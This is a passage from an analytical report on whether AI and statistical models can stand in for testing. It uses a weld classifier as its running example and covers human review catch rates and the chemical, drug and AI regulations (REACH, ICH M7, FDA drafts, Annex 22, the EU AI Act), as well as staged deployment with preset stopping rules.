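The evidence better supports keeping the human and AI judgments separate and combining them by a fixed rule. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, note that statistical combinations of independent human and AI judgments often beat either alone. A contractor could scan every weld that either the inspector or the classifier flags as cracked, and not let the inspector withdraw a flag after seeing the classifier's label.

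Reviewers need enough time. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit reduced accuracy from 47 to 33 percent on puzzles people attempted without AI. Among people who often used the chatbot, the limit reduced accuracy from 20 to 12 percent when the chatbot was wrong. It did not reliably make people worse at telling good advice from bad, so haste seems to have weakened their general reasoning. Patriot missile crews and, reportedly, the reviewers of Lavender's recommendations decided within seconds.

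Giving reviewers time to check an output helps little if they lack the authority to reject it. None of these experiments tested whether reviewers catch more errors when they can reject an output without being penalised for the delay. The argument for giving them that authority rests on common sense and on accidents such as the Patriot shootings, where crews worked in a culture that encouraged them to trust the system.

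Finally, reviewers have to see errors often enough to stay alert. If a classifier wrongly clears 1 weld in 1,000, an inspector who reviews 200 labels a day will see about one such error a week. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI model rarely makes errors, and so miss the few that occur. In several of the experiments above, half the advice was wrong, so those experiments may understate this problem.

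Payment and feedback together can help people reject wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants who received a small payment for each correct answer and immediate feedback rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent for the others. The experiment doesn't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, and participants still followed most of the wrong advice.

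Berger and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found only 10 in which participants were given the correct answers as they went along. Results tended to be better in those studies, especially when the AI also explained its answers. This suggests that the meta-analysis may underestimate human review, but none of the studies compared groups with and without feedback, so the difference could have other causes.

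Weld inspectors rarely get such feedback, because nobody learns that a weld was wrongly cleared until it leaks or somebody examines it again. A contractor could provide feedback by mixing images of welds known to be cracked, but labelled "sound", into an inspector's normal work and telling her afterwards which ones she missed. In a related approach, pilots learn how automation can fail and are encouraged to fly by hand sometimes to maintain their skills, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*.

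### Gross errors and the moral crumple zone

Defenders of human review can still argue that reviewers catch gross errors, and the evidence partly supports them. Participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment rejected wrong advice 20 percent of the time and right advice 7 percent of the time. The CORA physicians were also very good at resisting wrong answers that seemed to have no support. A reviewer who stops a classifier from passing a weld with a visible gap is worth having, even if she misses hairline cracks. This evidence justifies review as an additional safeguard, but it doesn't show how many plausible errors will get through.

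Defenders also say that having a person make the decision keeps someone accountable. If nobody has to sign for a weld, everyone involved can blame the software. A named inspector has a reason to be careful and can explain her decision to an investigator.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish objects that the human in an automated system may become a "moral crumple zone". In a 2019 passage quoted by The Straits Times, Elish argues that this person may bear "the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

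The Philadelphia driver was charged with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending when Newsday covered the NTSB's findings. She seems to deserve much of the blame, since she was drunk and speeding, but convicting her would not change an alert timer that resets after a brief glance. The NTSB also made recommendations to Ford and federal regulators, including better detection of distracted drivers.

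Accountability is a good reason to have a reviewer only if she could realistically have caught the error. An inspector who must approve 2,000 of a classifier's labels a day, working from the same images, can be blamed for a missed crack even though she had little chance of finding it. The manager who set that workload and chose to use the classifier without a test should also be answerable.

### The catch rate a reviewer needs

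If a model makes dangerous errors at a rate of e and the organisation can tolerate a rate of t, the reviewer has to catch at least a fraction 1 − t/e of those errors. The table shows this fraction for a tolerable rate of 1 in 1,000. The last column gives the number of planted errors a reviewer would have to catch, without missing any, to demonstrate that catch rate with 95 percent confidence, calculated from the zero-failure bound.

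| Model's dangerous error rate | Catch rate needed | Planted errors to catch without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 50% | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 29 |
| 1 in 20 | 98% | 149 |

If a model makes an error in 1 of every 100 cases and the target is 1 in 10,000, a reviewer would have to catch 99 percent of the model's errors. Demonstrating that the reviewer can do this would take about 300 planted errors.

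Physicians in the experiments fell far short of 90 percent. They reached the right answer in 34 percent of the cases that CORA got wrong, and in roughly 62 percent of the altered cases in Pakistan. A trained weld inspector with a good scanner may do far better, but the contractor has to measure her catch rate under normal conditions, with her usual workload and the classifier's label in view. The planted errors should also resemble the classifier's real mistakes. If they are all obvious cracks, the measured rate will be too high.

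Even if an organisation has measured a reviewer's catch rate, it doesn't know the model's error rate, e, unless someone has tested the model. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of the errors reduces them to a tenth, but the organisation doesn't know how many remain. If it can't put an upper limit on e, the reviewer's own miss rate has to meet the target. She would then need to be good enough to inspect the welds without the classifier, and paying her to examine every one would use up most of the saving.

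Review can supply the missing figure if the organisation keeps records. Suppose an inspector with a measured catch rate of 60 percent finds 12 false clearances among 2,000 labels. The classifier probably made about 20, or 1 in 100, and the inspector probably missed about eight of them. The contractor now has a rough estimate of both factors in the formula. The remaining error rate, about 1 in 250, is four times a target of 1 in 1,000.

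## Where do the rules let a prediction replace a test, and on what conditions?

Regulators of chemicals and medicines have long had to decide when a prediction can replace a test, because animal tests are slow and expensive and many people object to them. Their rules allow two shortcuts, but neither lets a company skip both testing the model and checking its individual predictions. EU chemicals law lets a company skip the test of a substance if a validated model has predicted the result. Similarly, a weld contractor might skip the ultrasonic scan of one weld because a well-tested classifier had labelled it "sound". A draft European rule for medicine factories would let a company test the model less if a person reviews its outputs.

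### The four conditions in EU chemicals law

REACH, the EU's main law on industrial chemicals, requires companies to register any substance they make or import at one tonne or more a year, and to report its hazards. Larger quantities require more tests. A company can replace some of these tests with results from a (quantitative) structure-activity relationship, or (Q)SAR, a computer model that predicts a substance's properties from its chemical structure.

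HSE's *General rules for adaptation given in UK REACH Annex 11* describes two kinds of model. A structure-activity model looks for features linked to a hazard, such as a group of atoms that reacts with DNA. A quantitative model relates a substance's characteristics to the size of an effect. For example, it might learn from past tests that substances which dissolve easily in fat tend to be more toxic to fish. Many quantitative models use machine learning, whereas experts often write the rules for structure-activity models by hand.

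Annex XI of REACH allows a company to use (Q)SAR results instead of testing if four conditions hold. REACHOnline's *Qualitative or Quantitative structure-activity relationship ((Q)SAR)* reproduces these conditions, and the last column of the table applies them to a weld classifier.

| Condition | What it means for a chemical | Equivalent for a weld classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Established scientific validity | Evidence shows that the model predicts this property well | Somebody has measured how many cracks the classifier misses on welds it wasn't trained on |
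| Substance inside the applicability domain | The model covers structures like this one | The weld's material, thickness and X-ray machine match the tested conditions |
| Result adequate for the purpose | The prediction is good enough to classify and label the substance or assess its risk | The output answers the contractor's question, such as how deep a crack is |
| Adequate documentation | A reader can check the model and the prediction | The file records the classifier's version, the image and the reasons for relying on the result |

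*Commission Regulation (EU) 2021/979* (2021), which has applied since January 2022, amended Annex XI's rules on existing data, on combining several sources of evidence and on comparison with similar substances. It did not change these four conditions.

The third condition can exclude even an accurate model. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which runs the registration system, gives the example of models that predict how quickly a substance breaks down in the environment (ECHA, 2019). These models can't replace the laboratory test on their own, because the test also has to identify what the substance breaks down into.

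Regulators judge whether a model is valid using principles agreed by OECD member countries. The developer should define exactly what the model predicts, disclose how it works, state its applicability domain, and report how well it fits the data used to build it and predicts new data. If possible, the developer should also explain the chemistry behind the predictions. According to HSE, the developer usually writes the report on the model, and the company that uses it writes a separate report on each prediction.

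Under Annex XI, the registering company judges whether its prediction meets the four conditions, and no outsider has to test the model. ECHA may review that judgment later. A company could therefore be tempted to try several models and submit the most favourable answer. ECHA advises companies to run every available model for the property and set aside predictions that fail any condition, unless they can explain why those predictions are still useful. If the remaining predictions differ slightly, the company should use the most cautious one. If they differ a lot, it has to consider whether the difference could change the risk assessment or the label.

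### Predicting a hazard but not its absence

The EU has a separate law for biocides, products such as disinfectants and rat poisons that control harmful organisms. It sets the same four conditions, but it accepts (Q)SAR results only as evidence of the "presence, but not the absence" of a dangerous property. If a model predicts that a biocide damages the eyes, the applicant can accept the hazard and skip the test, but a prediction of no damage can't replace the test on its own.

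REACH, by contrast, allows a model to show either the presence or the absence of a hazard, so the same model's prediction of "no hazard" could clear an industrial solvent but not a disinfectant. ECHA considers a model's reliability to be independent of the law it is used under, so the difference isn't due to better models. One plausible reason for the stricter rule is that manufacturers design biocides to harm living things, which makes a prediction of "no hazard" more likely to be wrong.

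REACH has a similar rule for some laboratory tests on cells. According to REACHOnline's *Annex XI*, a company may use a promising but not fully validated cell test to show that a substance is dangerous. It generally has to confirm a negative result with the standard test, unless a formal study has validated the cell test and the result meets conditions on adequacy and documentation. For this kind of test, a company therefore needs stronger evidence to clear a substance than to label it dangerous.

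A contractor that followed the biocides rule could repair every weld its classifier labelled "cracked" without inspecting it first, but would have to inspect every weld labelled "sound". No weld wrongly labelled "sound" would enter service uninspected, but the contractor would lose most of the classifier's saving, as in the earlier weld example. The rule suits models used mainly to find hazards, and offers little to an organisation that wants a model mainly to rule them out.

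### How often companies rely on predictions

ECHA's *The use of alternatives to testing on animals for the REACH Regulation* (2023) examined registrations for 12,439 substances up to July 2022. Companies used a (Q)SAR as the main way to meet an information requirement in 2.8 percent of cases. They used experiments on the substance in 30.9 percent of cases and read-across, which predicts a substance's properties from measurements on a similar substance, in 22.8 percent.

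These figures cover the predictions companies submit, not the ones ECHA accepts. ECHA doesn't give an acceptance rate, but it says that alternatives to standard tests, which include waivers as well as predictions, "often fail to comply with the legal requirements" and don't ensure safe use. When ECHA finds such a failure, it can order the missing test. Among substances registered at 100 to 1,000 tonnes a year, the share with an experimental study of harm to unborn offspring rose by up to 7.9 percentage points in three years, and ECHA considers its orders the likely reason.

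Companies use alternatives to testing most for the chemicals they produce in the largest quantities. Read-across, (Q)SARs, combined evidence and waivers together account for about 20 percent of cases in the lowest tonnage band and 59 percent in the highest. The higher bands require longer studies on more animals, so companies have more reason to avoid testing. But an error about a chemical produced by the thousand tonnes could also affect more people.

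HSE says (Q)SARs can reliably predict some simple properties, but are generally unsuitable as the only evidence of toxicity. They are more useful in combination with other evidence. For skin allergies, an OECD guideline combines computer predictions with chemical and cell tests by a fixed procedure, so the user doesn't have to decide how much weight to give each result.

### Mutagenic impurities in medicines

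Medicines are an important exception, because a company can sometimes clear an impurity using predictions alone. A drug may contain traces of by-products or of the chemicals used to make it. Some of these impurities are mutagenic, meaning they damage DNA and may cause cancer. Laboratories usually check for this with the Ames test, exposing bacteria to the chemical and counting the mutations.

ICH M7 is a guideline on these impurities from the International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and companies. Under the 2023 revision, the company first looks for existing test results. If it finds none, it runs the impurity's structure through two complementary (Q)SAR models. One applies rules written by experts, and the other has learned statistically from past test results. If neither model predicts that the impurity causes mutations, the company can treat it as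 non-mutagenic without an Ames test.

The two models should make different mistakes. An expert's rules may omit a mechanism chemists haven't recognised, while a statistical model may do badly on structures that are rare in its training data. But their mistakes aren't fully independent, because the experts and the statistical model learn from many of the same published Ames results.

The company can then ask an expert to review the predictions, which is particularly useful when the models disagree. For example, the statistical model might flag an impurity because it contains a particular ring of atoms. If the expert finds a closely related compound that has the same ring and tested negative in an Ames test, the warning may be a false alarm. The expert can also overrule a negative prediction after noticing a reactive group that neither model flagged.

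If an impurity lies outside one model's applicability domain, the guideline's official questions and answers don't allow a company to count this as a negative result without further assessment. An expert can compare the impurity with similar compounds that have been tested, examine its structure for groups that could react with DNA, or run another model of the same type whose domain covers it. If doubt remains, the company can run an Ames test or limit the impurity as if it were mutagenic.

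ICH M7 assigns every impurity to one of five classes.

| Class | What the company knows | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The impurity is a mutagen that causes cancer | Keep it below a limit based on its own potency |
| 2 | It is a mutagen, but nobody knows whether it causes cancer | Keep it below the general limit for mutagens |
| 3 | Its structure gives a warning that the drug's own structure doesn't share, and nobody has tested it | Apply the general limit or run an Ames test |
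| 4 | It has the same warning structure as the drug or a related compound, which tested negative | Treat it as an ordinary impurity |
| 5 | It has no warning structure, or test data show that the warning was false | Treat it as an ordinary impurity |

The general limit is 1.5 micrograms a day for lifelong treatment. ICH M7 bases it on a theoretical increase in cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 over a lifetime. The limit is higher for shorter treatments: 10 micrograms a day for up to ten years, 20 for up to a year and 120 for up to a month.

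The company can therefore avoid testing an impurity in two ways. It can show with two models that the impurity probably isn't mutagenic, or, even without a reassuring prediction, it can accept that the impurity might be mutagenic and keep exposure very low.

### How often a cleared impurity is mutagenic

*In silico methods combined with expert knowledge rule out mutagenic potential of pharmaceutical impurities* (Dobo, Greene and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of eight drug companies. When the companies' software predicted that compounds were not mutagenic, an average of 94 percent of those predictions matched the Ames test result. The figure rose to 99 percent after experts had interpreted the predictions.

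Human review did much better here than in most of the experiments with doctors. One likely reason is that chemists can look up test results for similar compounds, which the software may lack. But the companies were reporting on their own assessments, and their experts may have been unusually familiar with the compounds. The survey also found that using several models made no significant difference to how often a clearance was right, which raises doubt about the guideline's reliance on two.

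*Improvement of quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) tools for predicting Ames mutagenicity* (Honma, Kitazawa and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger exercise with less encouraging results for the models themselves. Developers used their models to predict Ames results they hadn't seen for about 12,000 chemicals. Most of the tools identified more than half of the mutagens, and the best were about 80 percent accurate overall. Laboratories agree with each other on the Ames test at close to the same rate, so part of the disagreement between predictions and test results may be due to the test rather than the models.

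To work out how often a cleared impurity is really mutagenic, we need three numbers. The base rate, b, is the share of impurities that are mutagenic. The sensitivity, s, is the share of mutagens that at least one of the two models flags. The specificity, c, is the share of harmless impurities that both models clear. The chance that a cleared impurity is mutagenic is

b(1 − s) / [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)c].

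Suppose a company has 1,000 untested impurities, of which 100 are mutagenic. The two models together flag 90 percent of the mutagens and miss 10. They clear 75 percent of the other 900 impurities, which is 675. The company therefore clears 685 impurities in total, of which 10, or 1.5 percent, are mutagenic.

The answer changes a lot with the base rate and the sensitivity. The table keeps the specificity at 75 percent.

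| Share of impurities that are mutagenic | Chance that a cleared one is mutagenic, if the models catch 90% | If they catch 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| 30% | 5.4% | 14.6% |

The same pair of models can therefore be wrong about 1 in 700 or 1 in 20 of the impurities they clear, depending on which chemicals a company tests with them. The survey's 99 percent figure may not apply to a company that uses many reactive ingredients. Similarly, a weld contractor may find a "sound" label less reliable on a site with poor welders than it was in the vendor's test.

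### How low exposure limits the harm

Once an impurity is cleared, the 1.5 microgram limit no longer applies, but other limits still do. Under ICH Q3A, a guideline on ordinary impurities, a drug taken at up to 2 grams a day can generally contain an impurity at up to 0.15 percent of the dose or 1 milligram a day, whichever is lower. Above that level, the company has to provide further evidence that the impurity is safe.

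We can use this to estimate the harm from a wrong clearance. In the table, we assume that the impurity is present at the maximum level, that the patient takes the drug for life and that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose. We also assume that a wrongly cleared mutagen causes a cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 at 1.5 micrograms a day. The last column shows that harm multiplied by the 1.5 percent chance from the example above.

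| Daily dose of the drug | Most impurity allowed per day | Added cancer risk if it is mutagenic | Added risk, given a 1.5% chance that it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 15 micrograms | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 700,000 |
| 100 mg | 150 micrograms | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 70,000 |
| 1 g | 1,000 micrograms | 1 in 150 | 1 in 10,000 |

For a low-dose drug, the small amount of impurity keeps the expected risk well below ICH M7's accepted level of 1 in 100,000, even though the models are sometimes wrong. For a drug with a daily dose of 1 gram, the worst-case risk is about ten times that level. Most patients would face less risk, because few take a drug for life, impurities are usually below the maximum, and the 1.5 microgram limit is low enough to cover mutagens more potent than most. Still, a company with a high-dose drug has more reason to pay for an Ames test than the guideline alone gives it.

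ICH M7 excludes a few groups of chemicals from its general limit of 1.5 micrograms a day because they are so potent that even this amount is too much. One group is the nitrosamines, which include NDMA, a contaminant that led to recalls of blood-pressure pills in 2018. The FDA's limit for NDMA is 0.096 micrograms a day, about a sixteenth of the general limit. A cap on exposure therefore protects patients only if the company can recognise the exceptionally dangerous chemicals.

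### The FDA's move away from animal tests

The FDA published a plan in April 2025 to reduce animal testing in drug development. When it released draft guidance on the alternatives in March 2026, it said it wanted to stop treating animal tests as the default source of safety information. The alternatives, called "new approach methodologies", include tests on human cells and miniature organs grown on chips. They also include computer models, according to Akin Gump's *FDA and NIH Take Actions to Reduce Reliance on Animal Testing* (2026).

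According to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing*, the draft *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development* (2026) lists four things developers should consider. The first is the context of use, which is the specific question a model's output helps to answer and the part the output plays in the answer. The others are whether the method reflects the relevant human biology, whether its results are reliable and reproducible, and whether it performs well enough for its intended role.

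Suppose a company has a model that predicts whether a drug will damage the liver. It might use the model to choose which of ten candidate drugs to study further, or to argue that it can start giving a drug to volunteers without an animal study of the liver. The second use needs much stronger evidence, so good performance in choosing candidates doesn't establish that the model is ready to replace the animal study.

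According to the National Law Review, the FDA's draft allows a method that hasn't been formally validated to address a particular safety concern as part of a larger body of evidence, if the method suits the purpose. This is looser than REACH's requirement that a method's validity be established. However, an FDA reviewer considers the evidence for each drug, whereas a company registering a chemical under REACH can rely on its prediction unless ECHA objects. The FDA also warns that accepting a method once doesn't mean approving it for general use.

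In September 2026 the FDA issued a rule that replaces many references to animal studies in its regulations with the broader term "nonclinical" studies. The new definition covers computer models as well as animal tests. The rule is due to take effect on 4 February 2027 unless the FDA receives significant objections and withdraws it. It doesn't create new testing requirements or guarantee that a model will be enough. The FDA still expects animal studies to matter for some harms that involve several organs at once, which a model of a single organ could easily miss.

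The March 2026 guidance is still a draft, and the FDA labels it "Not for implementation". A company that wants to replace an animal study with a prediction should ask the FDA about that specific use before dropping the study.

### Testing in proportion to risk

In January 2025 the FDA proposed a more general way to decide how much evidence an AI model needs. The draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not models that companies use only to discover new drugs.

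The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) notes that the process has seven steps. The company defines the question it wants to answer, the model's context of use and the risk from using it. It then plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that use.

According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA's AI Guidance*, model risk depends on model influence and decision consequence. Influence is how much the decision relies on the model compared with other evidence. Consequence is how much harm a wrong decision could do.

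One of the FDA's examples involves a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in a clinic for monitoring after a dose. The company now wants a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The model's influence is high because it alone determines who goes home, and the consequence of an error is high because a participant could have the reaction with no medical staff nearby. The company would therefore need strong evidence that the model works.

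In another example, a factory uses a model to check images of vials for any that contain the wrong amount of an injectable drug. The factory also measures the contents of a sample of vials before it releases the batch. These measurements reduce the model's influence because they give the factory a second source of evidence about the batch.

If the evidence for a model is inadequate, the company can test the model more rigorously, add other evidence so that less depends on the model, put controls around its use, change the modelling approach, or narrow or abandon the use. A weld contractor could rely less on its classifier by also scanning one weld in ten with ultrasound. The scans would reveal a high miss rate across the pipeline, but they wouldn't catch a rare error in the other nine welds.

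This framework is close to the position that testing should scale with risk, and leaves room for less testing when a model has little influence or an error would do little harm. Its weakness is that the company makes the first judgment of both influence and harm. A company could claim that its model has little influence because a person makes the decision, even if that person nearly always follows the model. To support such a claim, the company should measure how often people correctly overrule the model.

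The FDA hasn't made this framework binding. In mid-2026, its page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still listed the January 2025 version, along with ten principles that the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published in January 2026. Spontoni (2026) reports in *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* that the principles also call for a clear context of use and a risk-based approach, and that they are voluntary.

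The FDA has taken a stricter position on AI agents in drug factories. Michael Davis, the acting head of its drug centre, has said that drug makers' quality units must clear every output, as the agency had already told Purolea. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against "Over-Reliance" on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) raises the question of how thorough this review has to be. A company would have a reason to pay for testing if it could then review a well-tested tool less closely, but it gains much less from the test if the reviewer is equally exposed to blame however well the tool has performed.

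### Less testing in exchange for human review

The EU and PIC/S, an international group of medicine inspectorates, have proposed rules that explicitly let more review make up for less testing. PIC/S's draft *Annex 22*, published in July 2025, covers machine-learning models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity in medicine factories. A typical model might inspect vials and reject those that contain particles.

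A manufacturer that wants a model to replace its human vial inspectors would normally have to test the model on representative cases, including rare ones. The manufacturer sets the pass mark in advance, and the model has to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. The manufacturer therefore has to know how many defective vials its inspectors miss, which many organisations have never measured.

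The testers can work for the same manufacturer, but staff who have seen the test data shouldn't train the model. If a factory is too small to keep the two groups separate, anyone who might have seen the test data can help train the model only if they work with a colleague who hasn't seen it. This provides some of the technical independence that IEEE describes, but not managerial or financial independence.

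The draft allows the manufacturer to put less effort into testing the model if a person makes the final decision using its output. In return, the manufacturer must define the person's responsibility, monitor their training and performance, and keep records. Depending on how critical the process is and how well the manufacturer has tested the model, it may also have to review or test every output.

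A manufacturer therefore can't assume that an inspector will catch the model's mistakes. But the draft doesn't set a minimum catch rate, and an inspector can be consistent while missing the same kind of defect every time.

People who review AI outputs one at a time can miss errors that show up only across many outputs. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company that used AI to rate the seriousness of production problems. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. The team noticed that one site never received a "high" only after somebody compared several months of ratings. The model had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, while this site packaged them. It gave lower ratings when words such as "sterile" were missing.

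The reviewers could have found this problem with simple arithmetic. If 20 percent of production problems deserve a "high" rating, the chance that 40 in a row would all deserve a lower rating is 0.8⁴⁰, or about 1 in 7,500. Because no single rating provides this evidence, an organisation that relies on human review should also examine the outputs in groups, by site, material or machine. Bhandari's client now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it wasn't trained on.

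Under the draft, manufacturers should also check regularly whether new inputs are still within the tested range, and should consider having the model return "undecided" when its confidence is very low. They should assess whether any change to the model or the process requires a new test, and justify a decision not to run one.

Not every model's predictions can replace a test. For critical uses, the draft Annex 22 excludes models that keep learning during use, models that can give different answers to the same input, and generative AI, even with human review. The draft would probably have forbidden Purolea's use of AI agents to write manufacturing instructions. Some of the roughly 1,300 consultation comments supported allowing generative AI. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the EMA is reassessing the exclusion and arranged a workshop for the summer of 2026. The EMA has said it expects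 a final text by the end of 2026.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to many more fields, and the duties it places on developers matter most for systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components used in supplying water, gas and electricity, and systems that affect people's access to jobs or education.

For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, the developer can assess its own compliance. It still has to test the system against measures it set in advance, manage the risks and document the results. But the Act doesn't require an independent test of, for example, a model that controls the pressure in a gas network. Some biometric systems may need outside assessment. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts, goes through the product's own approval process, which may also involve an outside body.

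The developer has to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. An organisation that uses the system has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The requirement for authority addresses one lesson of the Patriot shootings.

However, the Act doesn't require the organisation to measure how many of the system's errors its reviewers catch. A power company could comply with this part of the Act by appointing a trained operator with full authority to override a model, even if the operator misses most of the model's errors. Annex 22's requirement to monitor the reviewer's performance would compensate better for a missing test.

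Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028. Until the relevant date, an organisation can't assume that a high-risk system on the EU market has been assessed under the Act, even by its developer.

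### What compensates for the missing test

The rules differ in what they allow a company to leave untested. REACH, the biocides law and ICH M7 concern tests of a substance, while Annex 22 and the AI Act concern tests of the model.

| Rule | What may go untested | What compensates | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| REACH | The substance | A valid model used inside its domain, with an adequate and documented result | The registering company, subject to later review by ECHA |
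| EU biocides law | The substance, if the model predicts a hazard | The same four conditions, and acceptance of the hazard | The authority that evaluates the application |
| ICH M7 | The impurity | Clean results from two models with expert review where needed, or very low exposure | The drug company, subject to the regulator's review |
| FDA guidance on animal testing (draft) | Some effects on animals | A method that suits the context of use, often with other evidence | The FDA, for each application |
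| FDA credibility framework (draft) | Parts of a low-risk model's performance | Other evidence, or a small consequence if the model is wrong | The company proposes and the FDA reviews |
| Annex 22 (draft) | Part of the model's performance | A trained and monitored reviewer, who may have to check every output | The manufacturer, subject to inspection |
| EU AI Act | Many high-risk systems, by outsiders | The developer's own tests, documentation and human oversight | The developer, for most listed uses |

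### Conditions that carry over to other fields

ICH M7 works partly because chemists have run the same inexpensive test on thousands of substances and understand fairly well how chemicals react with DNA. Developers can compare a new model's predictions with those results, and an expert can look for a tested substance that is similar to a new impurity. A contractor with a new alloy has no such results to draw on. To validate its classifier, it would have to collect and examine welds, which is the testing the classifier was meant to replace.

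An applicability domain is also less useful without past tests, because it then rests on the developer's opinion alone. It can still prevent uses that everyone agrees are unsuitable.

Other conditions can be met without a large record. Any organisation can define the context of use before it sees the results, document the model version it relied on and reassess the model after a change. It can also follow the biocides rule by acting on warnings without treating the absence of a warning as proof of safety, though frequent false warnings could lead to unnecessary action.

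An organisation can apply a similar limit on exposure only when it can restrict the harm without relying on the model. A gas company that doubts a classifier's "sound" labels could run a new pipeline at low pressure until inspectors have examined the welds, much as a drug company can keep an untested impurity below 1.5 micrograms a day. A surgeon who follows a navigation system towards an artery has no comparable way to limit the harm.

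## Can a system be put to use first and tested in use?

A gas company that runs a new pipeline at low pressure could start using a weld classifier before any outsider has tested it, and learn from the results. The best argument for doing so is that current practice also harms people. If a model would prevent some of that harm, waiting for a test means more people get hurt.

### The cost of waiting for safer cars

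In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road-safety regulator, said that 35,200 people had died on the country's roads the year before. He asked how many more would die while everyone waited for perfect automated cars, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tried to answer him in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report for RAND. They compared how many people would die on the roads if automated cars were released once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver, or only once they were 75 or 90 percent safer. They used 500 scenarios that differed in when the cars arrived, how fast people adopted them and how fast they improved, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*.

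Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that, in nearly all conditions, releasing the cars early saved more lives over 15 years than waiting. Over the longer term, waiting did not reduce deaths in any scenario, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Part of the advantage of early release comes from assuming that cars improve faster once they are on the road.

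The comparison also assumes that the cars are 10 percent safer when they are released. Kalra's earlier study with Paddock found that detecting a 20 percent difference in death rates would take 11 billion miles of driving. Detecting a 10 percent difference would take roughly four times as many, so no regulator could confirm it by counting deaths before release.

Suppose automated cars did a tenth of US driving. If humans did that driving instead, about 3,500 people would die each year.

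| Safety of the automated cars | Change in deaths per year |
|---|---|
| 10% more dangerous than human drivers | 350 more |
| 10% safer | 350 fewer |
| 90% safer | 3,150 fewer |

If the cars are 10 percent safer and never improve, releasing them ten years early saves 3,500 lives. But early crashes may frighten the public, and if that delays the cars that are 90 percent safer by more than about 13 months, the early release causes more deaths than it prevents. Faster improvement would strengthen the case for early release, so the answer depends on whether use speeds up learning more than early crashes slow adoption, and nobody has good data on both.

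Early release can also shift harm from one group to another. A passenger chooses to ride in an automated car, but a cyclist beside it has no say and may die in a crash that a human driver would have avoided. Public-health measures often impose some risk on people who didn't choose it, so this objection isn't decisive against a car known to be safer. It is much stronger against a car whose safety is a guess, because the cyclist then becomes a test subject without having agreed to it.

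### Staged use, step by step

Staged use is meant to provide some of the benefit of early release while limiting the damage. A weld contractor could do it in four steps.

First, the contractor runs the classifier silently. Inspectors examine every weld as before, without seeing its labels, and somebody later compares the labels with the inspectors' findings. Researchers did this with Epic's newer sepsis model at nine Massachusetts hospitals. Silent running exposes nobody to the model's mistakes, but it can't show how inspectors will behave once they see the labels. It also can't reveal a crack that both the inspector and the classifier missed, unless the contractor sends some welds for a better examination.

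The next step is a limited release, in which the contractor acts on the labels at one site, on pipes where a leak would do little harm, and keeps enough inspectors to return to the old method at short notice.

Third, the contractor monitors the classifier under a stopping rule set in advance. Suppose the contractor can tolerate one false clearance per 1,000 welds labelled "sound". During the limited release, it scans 1,000 such welds with ultrasound and stops using the classifier as soon as it finds a fourth false clearance.

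| True rate of false clearances | Chance that the rule stops the release |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 200 | 73% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% |

The rule rarely stops a classifier that meets the target and almost always stops a very bad one, but about a quarter of the time it fails to stop one that is five times worse than the target. The contractor could stop at three failures instead, but this would cause more false alarms. It should choose the number before the release, because a manager who has already dismissed the inspectors can find an excuse for each failure.

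Finally, if the classifier passes, the contractor extends it to more sites or more demanding pipes. Whenever this brings in new materials or equipment, the classifier is extrapolating again, so the contractor has to repeat the earlier steps for those welds.

### The price of learning from failures

If a model fails with probability p per use, its first failure comes, on average, after about 1/p uses. A classifier that checks 200 welds a day and fails once in 1,000 uses will, on average, produce its first dangerous output in about a week.

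The zero-failure bound requires about 3/p uses without a failure. In that many uses, a model whose true failure rate is exactly p would fail about three times on average. The number is the same whether p is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, because a rarer failure needs a proportionally longer trial. An organisation that runs the trial on real cases should therefore ask whether it could bear three failures. Repairing three welds after a pressure test might cost a few thousand pounds, but three ruptures beside a school would be intolerable, however long the pipeline ran before the first.

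Stopping at the first failure reduces the expected harm only if somebody notices the failure at once. If the 1-in-1,000 classifier clears 200 welds a day and a cracked weld takes a year to leak, the contractor will have put about 50 cracked welds into service over 250 working days by the time the first leak appears. Testing in use suits errors that show up quickly and are reversible.

### How safe operation builds confidence

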